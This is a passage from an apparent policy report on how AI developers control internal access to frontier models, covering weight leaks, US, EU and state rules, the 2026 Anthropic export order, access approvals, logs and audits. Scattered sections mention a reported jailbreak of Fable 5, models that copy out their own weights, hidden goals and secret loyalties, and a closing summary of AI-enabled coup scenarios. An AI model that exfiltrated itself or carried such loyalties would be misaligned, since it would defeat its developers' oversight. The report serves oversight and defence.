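OpenAI's own oversight did not work well either. Its board of directors was separate from the joint safety board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the matter as "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also relays that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps the advice came from staff who did not know that Microsoft had ignored it.

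A company could argue that a trial with some users in one country is a test rather than a release. The 2023 wording makes this hard to argue, since the public was using the model through a Microsoft product, but nobody outside the companies has seen the 2022 rules. Calder's entitlements would avoid the argument by listing who may send queries, so a trial on the public would need its own approval, whatever the team called it.

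More fundamentally, the board seems to have had no technical way to enforce its decisions. Within one company, the platform can block a version from being served to customers until the record contains a signed approval. That would not have restrained Microsoft if Microsoft controlled the platform and could change the rule. OpenAI would have needed to control something Microsoft needed to run the model, such as the key to decrypt the weights, and to release it only to machines running software that both companies had approved. This arrangement slows work down, and a company that has invested billions in its partner may refuse it.

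### Partners who lose what they receive

A partner can also lose control of a model without wanting to deploy it. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a capable language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the specialised French lab Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and, in Mensch's words, "distributed quite openly" to selected customers. A watermark may help a developer trace a leak but doesn't help it recover the copies.

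Meta had lost control of a model in a similar way a year earlier. It gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone shared them on the message board 4chan. Neither model was dangerous by today's standards. But in both cases, the developer chose which outsiders received the weights, and any recipient's employees could then share them more widely.

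Google's terms for its cyber partners show how a company can share a capability while keeping more control over it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers selected organisations a model called Gemini for cyber, for use in CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs software flaws. Google checks each organisation's background. Partners may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration-testing teams, and must require individual logins and track what employees do. They may not share or resell access. They may carry out dual-use tasks such as analysing malware, but only for defence or academic research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the programme under trusted access, but it is unclear whether Gemini for cyber is a version of Argon.

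Calder would want the same rules for its own staff, so it is odd that Google has published them for partners and not for employees. The rules also leave much of the enforcement to the partner. The programme serves Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners that Google trusts, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. If, to use invented numbers, 500 partners each gave 20 people access, 10,000 people would have it. At the invented rate used earlier, 1 abuser a year for every 10,000 people, the chance of at least one abuser in a year would be about 63 per cent. Google could at least cut off anyone it caught. But if the partner forwards everyone's requests under a single company login, Google has the confused deputy problem again, with the partner as the deputy. Individual logins solve this only if the user's identity reaches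 Google.

In May 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that an employee of xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, had accidentally published an API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's main model, and others appeared to be for use with internal data from Elon Musk's other companies, SpaceX, Tesla and X. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. An entitlement for one version and one purpose would have exposed one model instead of at least 60, and a credential that expired after ten minutes would have been useless almost at once.

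Amazon's Nitro servers keep its operators out of customers' workloads, but the company has not published a list of which of its product groups can use an unreleased model. Meta and SpaceXAI haven't either. The leaks from Meta and xAI are evidence about particular failures but don't reveal what either company's ordinary rules were.

### Switching models off to save money

Companies sometimes take AI models away from staff. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that businesses including the bank Citi had withdrawn strong AI models from employees to cut costs. In November 2025, Reuters described an Amazon memo that steered engineers towards Kiro, the company's own coding tool, and said Amazon did not plan to support additional outside tools for AI development. Neither decision was about dangerous capabilities. Citi uses frontier models but doesn't develop them, so its example shows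 only that a large employer can remove a model from staff who rely on it. A developer that controls its own serving platform ought to find it easier to do this.

A switch designed to save money may still leave too many people with access to a dangerous model. Suppose Calder withdraws such a model from 5,000 employees, but 2 per cent keep access through an old key or a product that nobody updated. Nearly all the spending would stop, which would satisfy the finance department, but 100 people could still use the model. At the same invented rate, there would be about a 1 per cent chance each year that at least one of them abuses it.

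## Laws on internal use and on access by foreign staff

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models. Most rules on internal use are much milder. California, New York and the European Union expect developers to document how they manage the risks and to report on them, but mostly let companies decide which employees get access. These rules apply to both specialised labs and companies with many products, whereas the export-control order was aimed at one specialised lab.

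### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Calder's lab would qualify even if it had no revenue of its own.

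Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must cover three matters that bear directly on internal access:

- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties"
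- managing "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models"

The act does not define "extensively". If Calder gave a new model to 500 of its 100,000 employees, it could argue that the review was not yet due.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office may show these summaries only to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". California does not apply a need-to-know rule to the employees who use the model.

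The act treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade human control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition could cover an employee who gets help with a pathogen from a helpful-only model, but it might not cover one who personally directs a model's cyberattack, because a human is overseeing the model.

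The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on internal use but is stricter in several places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, and the developer needs the regulator's agreement to report less often than every three months. The governor signed the act's final amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

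Even a three-month reporting schedule can miss the whole period in which a model is used only internally. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before its announcement. If summaries are due every 91 days and internal use starts at a random point in that cycle, a period of that length has a 54 per cent chance of falling entirely between two summaries.

### What the EU Code adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

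The Code deals with insiders much more directly than the American laws do. It defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and adds accidental leaks. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and a model that copies out its own weights. Signatories agree to protective measures such as:

- a registry of every device and location that stores the weights
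- access to the weights for "only required software and persons", with a check at least every six months
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without a hardened interface
- background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights
- periodic tests of employees' integrity

Many of these measures resemble RAND's controls, and the Code names RAND's report as relevant guidance. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. It may also skip the security measures for a model less capable than one already available for public download.

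The phrase "required software and persons" is the closest thing in the three texts to a need-to-know rule for company staff. But it concerns access to weights, and it is unclear whether it covers employees who only send queries. Their use would still matter in the broader risk assessment, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

Signatories may proceed with "the use of the model" only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market, or when something later undermines the case for its safety, so companies can use a model internally without one. Before the model goes on the market, they run lighter tests at points they choose, which may depend on who has access. Calder, for example, could run a test when a model reaches its hundredth internal user. The Code suggests that at least 20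 business days is usually appropriate for the more rigorous evaluations, compared with the 24 hours that Anthropic spent on Mythos Preview before wider internal use.

The report to the EU's AI Office is also due by market launch. It must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and how the safeguards differ between versions. The Code sets no deadline for reporting on a model that never goes on sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2. California's quarterly summaries suit that case better.

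| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report on internal use | Large frontier developers | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories with the most advanced models |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | By market launch, then usually every six months for the most capable models on sale |
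| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025 |

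The AI Office can enforce the EU rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

The maximum penalties for a large company differ widely. If Calder had a turnover of $200 billion, the EU could fine it up to $6 billion, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. However, California and New York can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes a specific promise about internal access in that framework enforceable, but it may also encourage companies to keep their promises vague.

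The rules on theft differ just as much. If a Calder engineer copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, Calder would have five days to report the breach under the Code. In California and New York, the theft would not be a "critical safety incident", because unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### A risk report for each major internal model

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a think-tank paper by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A company would produce one whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would include an argument for why internal use is safe. The reports would cover models deployed between quarterly summaries and models that never go on sale.

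The report would examine two sources of harm, insiders and models that misbehave by themselves. For each, it would assess means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. Calder's report could contain entries like these:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | How much a helpful-only version helps with a pathogen | Signs of grievance or outside pressure among staff | Forty people can query it, and six can reach the weights |
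| Model | Skill at hacking and at hiding its actions | Results of tests for hidden goals | Networks and passwords that its agents can reach |

Serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one of them. Access controls mainly reduce opportunity, and using a version of the model without the dangerous ability reduces means. Motive is the hardest of the three to measure.

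Maheshwari and colleagues would limit most reporting to the most capable or highest-risk internal model, and would send the details about insiders mainly to regulators in confidence. The confidentiality seems sensible, because a public list of weaknesses in staff vetting would help a malicious applicant get hired.

But a report can cover only the routes to a model that its writers think of. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, left out the contractor platforms where its classifiers were off. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to list every group with access, including outside contractors, before discussing risk.

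### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Unlike these rules, export controls can treat employees differently based on their nationality. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after testing it with the US government. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter restricting its export. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring "an individually-validated license" before any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those working for Anthropic in the United States.

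Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the concern. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that the technique had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too.

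Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had raised the concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration says Anthropic did not take it seriously. Amazon's security findings about Anthropic's model thus helped to trigger an order that cut off customers worldwide.

Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. It said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Noelle Murata, an executive at the security company Xcape, told ClearanceJobs that ordinary identity systems and location blocking cannot enforce a rule based on citizenship, which an internet address does not reveal.

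On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. A second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign national employees, as well as a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", though the list could be changed at any time. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

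| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Licence required for every foreign national | Licence required for every foreign national |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence required for approved organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence still required |
| After 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The head of Commerce's export bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the original order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

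OpenAI also accepted a limit on 26 June, though it was not under an export order. At the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI called this a temporary step that should not become the long-term default.

### What happened to Anthropic's own staff

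How Anthropic handled its employees' access between 12 and 26 June is not public. The company said it was removing access for "all users", but most of its statement concerned customers. It may have cut off every employee, cut off only foreign nationals, or applied for licences. Cutting off only foreign nationals should have been easier among staff than among customers, because US employers must check every new employee's right to work.

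However, a list of employees' nationalities would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that foreign staff can also reach a model indirectly, through internal tools, agents and anything else that forwards requests to it. This is the confused deputy problem again. Calder could block a Canadian engineer's request through such a tool only if the tool passed on the engineer's identity with the request.

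The 26 June exemption also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but they still needed one for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. This distinction made little sense for staff, because the reported jailbreak was in Fable 5 and foreign employees working on its safeguards still could not test it without a licence. It made some sense for customers, since a short list of approved defenders is easier to supervise than the general public.

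### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". This is called a deemed export. If a French engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file at Calder's office in California, the law treats Calder as having exported the file to France. If the engineer had a US green card, which grants permanent residence, they would not count as a foreign person.

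Whether a company needs a licence usually depends on the technology and the country. The Commerce Department can also privately notify one company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce sent Anthropic a letter of this kind, citing a rule about military intelligence in specific countries but applying it to foreign nationals from every country.

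The main legal dispute is over the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's export bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

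It is hard to see why distillation should make every answer a controlled release. Commerce could argue that distillation lets answers carry a model's abilities abroad, and Anthropic has warned that foreign labs copy its models this way. But object code, the machine-readable form of a program, poses a similar risk because a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it, and the export rules still exclude it from deemed exports.

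The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The argument seems more convincing for a working exploit than for a corrected spelling mistake. But it doesn't fit the June order well, because the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers.

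The critics have the better argument about queries, but an order covering only foreign employees who handle model weights would have a firmer legal basis. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce would still have to show that the weights were subject to its controls, and the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have put advanced model weights on the control list.

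On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, but this did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose them. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI cloud products, including tools that find software flaws.

### Nationality compared with need-to-know

A nationality rule has some practical advantages. An employer can check a passport but may struggle to verify a stated purpose, and a manager cannot waive the rule for a popular colleague. A foreign government may also have more power over its own citizens, for example by threatening relatives at home. A need-to-know rule would not stop someone under that kind of pressure whose job requires access.

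A nationality rule would not have stopped insiders such as Aldrich Ames, the Walker spy ring, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who were all American. It could have stopped Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, but it would also have excluded all the foreign colleagues who stole nothing.

Invented numbers can help to compare the rules. Suppose 5,000 people at Calder can use a dangerous model, 2,000 of them foreign nationals, but only 200 people need it, 80 of them foreign nationals. To favour the nationality rule, suppose also that each foreign national has a 5 in 10,000 chance of abusing their access in a year, compared with 1 in 10,000 for everyone else.

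| Rule | People with access | Expected abusers per year |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| No foreign nationals | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Need-to-know | 200 | 0.052 |
| Both rules | 120 | 0.012 |

The need-to-know rule works much better here than the nationality rule, even with an assumption that favours the nationality rule. It also disrupts less work, because the people who lose access did not need it. Using both rules reduces the risk further but removes access for 80 people who need the model for their work. The nationality rule does better if most staff need the model. If 4,000 people did, need-to-know alone would leave about one expected abuser a year, compared with 0.3 under the nationality rule. A nationality rule is therefore most useful for widely used models, but it would also disrupt the most work there.

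Governments often restrict access by both citizenship and need-to-know. US agencies, for example, normally give security clearances only to citizens, and then show them only the information their work requires. Companies have less freedom to do this, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin and limits discrimination by citizenship. A company that adopted a nationality rule without a legal order could face lawsuits from its own staff.

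Calder could best prepare by granting access on a need-to-know basis and keeping a separate nationality filter that it turns on only when the law requires it. The filter would have to cover agents and internal tools as well as people. If another order like June's arrived, Calder could then remove foreign employees' access to one model within minutes without changing anyone else's access.

That would solve the technical problem but not the staffing problem, which could be worse at a multinational than it was at Anthropic. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, so a similar order against a Gemini model could deny access to many of the people who built it, including some of those best able to fix whatever had worried the government.

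## Who approves access and who checks the approvers

Governments rarely order a company to cut off a group of its employees, so someone inside the company usually decides who may use a dangerous model. Someone else then has to catch bad decisions. Companies publish little about how they approve access, so Calder is the main example here. There is more evidence about outside assessors, but nearly all of it comes from the specialised labs Anthropic and OpenAI.

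### Requests, renewals and overrides

Suppose a developer on Calder's payments team asks for the flaw-finding model. The developer's manager confirms that the project is real, but an access officer in another division makes the decision. The manager wants the project finished on time and might approve anything that speeds it up, while the officer has no stake in the project. If the officer needs the model, a colleague decides whether to approve the request.

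In October 2024, Anthropic planned a similar process for access to model weights. Access would require a hardware key, a justification and an employee's approval, and would be temporary and limited to the fewest permissions needed. The plans were non-binding, and Anthropic did not specify whether the approver had to come from a different team.

Entitlements need an end date because people seldom hand back access they have stopped using. Suppose 3,000 people at Calder hold one, and each year 600 of them change jobs or finish the work that justified it. If entitlements last a year and reviewers refuse to renew the unneeded ones, each unneeded entitlement remains active for about six months on average, so at any time about 300 people have access they shouldn't. With 90-day entitlements, the number falls to about 74. But reviewers would face about 12,000 renewals a year instead of 3,000, or nearly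 50 each working day, and might start approving everything. Calder could reduce the number of renewals by automatically ending entitlements unused for 30 days.

Some requests can't wait for an officer's approval. If attackers break into Calder's network at three in the morning, its defenders may need the unfiltered model at once. Under an emergency procedure, Calder could give access to people it had named in advance, end that access after eight hours, and have a reviewer from another team read the log the next day. A team that declares an emergency every week probably either needs an ordinary entitlement or is avoiding the normal approval process.

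Orders from the chief executive are harder to handle, because the chief executive can fire an officer who refuses them. Officers will sometimes be wrong, so Calder could let executives overrule a refusal, but require a second signature from a board member and notify the whole board the same day. Nobody should be able to turn off the log, or an executive could override the rules without leaving a record.

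In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. This gives the trust a say in who examines the executives' decisions, though apparently not in who may use a model.

### What a usage log must record

An auditor may arrive months after the event and will have little else to go on. For each request, Calder's log should therefore contain:

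- the person who made it, and every agent or product that passed it on
- the fingerprint of the version that answered
- the classifiers that actually ran, with their scores
- the entitlement that allowed the request, and who approved it
- the full text of the request and answer, and any action the model took in other software

A separate record should cover every approval, refusal, renewal and override. Its entry for classifiers matters because staff can be wrong about how they are set, as when Anthropic's internal-use flag turned off both blocking and the logging of it.

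Storage costs don't justify keeping only summaries. If 10,000 people each made 100 requests a day, at 10 kilobytes a request, a year of logs would come to less than 4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Agents might multiply that by a hundred, but a company that trains frontier models can afford it. Calder should also keep logs for at least a year, because serious incidents can take a long time to discover. Anthropic took about seven months to discover an incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and would have had no transcripts of it to search if it had deleted them after 90 days.

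Complete logs contain every dangerous answer the model has given, so reading them requires an entitlement too. People should not be able to change the logs of their own activity. In 2024, Anthropic planned to store its main security logs centrally and to check, both manually and automatically, who had opened model weights. It also planned to plant decoys, including fake weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one deserves immediate attention and is much easier to interpret than an alarm about unusual use of a real model.

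### Two abusers among 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 people at Calder can query a dangerous model and two of them are abusing it. An automated detector that scans the logs catches 90 per cent of abusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Abusers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 9,998 |
| Flagged, on average | 1.8 | 100 |

The chance that a flagged person is an abuser is

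(0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 9,998) ≈ 1.8%.

About 98 of every 100 people the detector flags have done nothing wrong, because abusers are so rare. If Calder ran it every month, analysts would deal with about 1,200 false alarms a year.

A second check helps a good deal. Suppose an analyst reads the log of each flagged person, recognises 90 per cent of the real abusers and wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the others. About 1.6 abusers and 5 innocent people remain under suspicion, so roughly one suspect in four is guilty. But the two checks catch only 81 per cent of abusers, compared with 90 per cent for the first check alone.

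Cutting the number of users to 200 would reduce the false alarms to about two, few enough for an analyst to read each person's log carefully. Each alarm would be no more likely to be correct, though, if abusers were just as rare among those users. However many alarms there are, an analyst should discreetly check the log before anyone loses access or is accused. Staff who have seen a hundred colleagues wrongly suspected are unlikely to help the security team find the real abuser.

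### Internal auditors who report to the board

Analysts who look for employees abusing their access don't usually check whether the access officers are doing their jobs. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose giving this wider task to internal auditors, who may be staff or sometimes an outside firm. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report directly to its board, so the managers under review don't control what the board hears.

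The proposal divides the work into three levels. The ratings in the table come from Gomez and colleagues, and the questions are ones that Calder's auditors might ask:

| Level | Question at Calder | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the biology classifier catch disguised requests? | Fast | High |
| System | Do logging and entitlements work on every route to the model? | Moderately fast | Medium |
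| Governance | Have executives followed the override rule? | Slowly | Low |

Internal access falls mostly under the system and governance levels. This makes suitable auditors easier to find, because ordinary computer security auditors already have most of the skills for system audits, while testing a model requires scarce specialists.

Auditors could pick 50 entitlements at random and ask for the evidence behind each. If a tenth of all entitlements were unjustified, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 1 per cent were unjustified, there would be a 60 per cent chance of finding none. Random sampling can therefore reveal that approvers have become careless, but it would probably miss a single corrupt approval. To find one, auditors would have to examine the riskiest entitlements individually.

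Gomez and colleagues also consider who should do the audits and how often. An in-house team keeps secrets better but may be less independent than an outside firm. If a chief audit executive inside the company brought in outside specialists, the company could give each of them a different level of access. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three of them. More frequent audits would burden development and safety teams, but the company could also use continuous checks and quick reviews when something changes.

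Internal audit is standard at publicly listed companies, so Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon presumably have audit departments, but it is less clear whether those departments examine access to frontier models. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers covered a company's overall controls as well as particular technical claims. An audit department also depends on a board willing to act, and they cite earlier warnings that independence is hard to preserve at fast-moving companies run by their founders.

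### Channels for staff to report violations

Employees may notice problems between audits. Anthropic has a formal policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them from retaliation. A new version of the reporting policy, introduced internally in February 2026 and published in March, added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

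The informal route could be especially useful in a company that compartmentalises its projects, because an employee who sees one piece of a project often can't tell whether anyone approved the rest. At Calder, a serving engineer who noticed heavy use of a restricted model at night could ask, without accusing anyone, whether it was authorised.

A written policy does not show whether staff trust it, and Anthropic's announcement did not include how many reports the company had received or what happened to them. Publishing a yearly count would help, though a low count could mean either that little goes wrong or that people are afraid to report problems.

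### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

One reason to admit outsiders is that employees depend on the company for their pay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason, which is that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment.

Anthropic moved first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal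 tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower assignments. Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

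The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Covert misbehaviour by models | Quality of internal alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
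| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | Own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | A few categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors may tell readers about redactions or how these affected their conclusions. The details on Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

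The restrictions on assessors' conversations with employees are a serious weakness. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders see what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

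Transluce's publishing restriction could leave the public uninformed about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's board will be somewhat better informed, because its Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an assessor can achieve and how redaction limits it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An assessor that could publish only what suited Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

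Redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, and for this assessment it could redact anything non-public. This was much broader than the redaction categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement.

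Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot order it to do anything. The point about revocation most weakens Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, whose powers come from law.

Cotra (2026) makes a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: people talk of "auditing" before anyone has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. This is convincing about a model's hidden goals but much less so about access, since an ordinary auditor can check in minutes whether a former contractor's login still works. Unfortunately, OpenAI's announced assignments concentrate on how models behave and do not clearly include who can use them. METR's assignment at Anthropic is broad enough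 to cover access if METR chooses to examine it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the nearest public equivalent for multi-product companies, a pilot in which Google and Meta took part alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. The pilot concerned misbehaving agents, so it is weak evidence about how Google or Meta approves access for people.

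Using assessors also gives more people access to a company's secrets. METR limits access among its own staff with six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

### When only a few people have the model

Audits and assessors matter most for the smallest compartments, where few colleagues could notice members secretly using a model for their own purposes.

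Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider an extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who seized power needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. They argue that AI more capable than humans could remove this obstacle in several ways. Leaders could replace people who might refuse with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that security tests don't detect. A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in cyberattacks, strategy or weapons design.

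Compartments contribute most directly to exclusive use. They could also make a model's secret loyalties easier to hide, because fewer people would examine how it was trained. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research similarly worry that a company using AI to speed up its own AI research could accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

These scenarios are hypothetical, whereas employees have already stolen secrets from AI companies. But the harm would be so much greater that a company should not dismiss these scenarios for lack of precedent. The harm would also be difficult to correct, since the people responsible would control the best tools for preventing an investigation.

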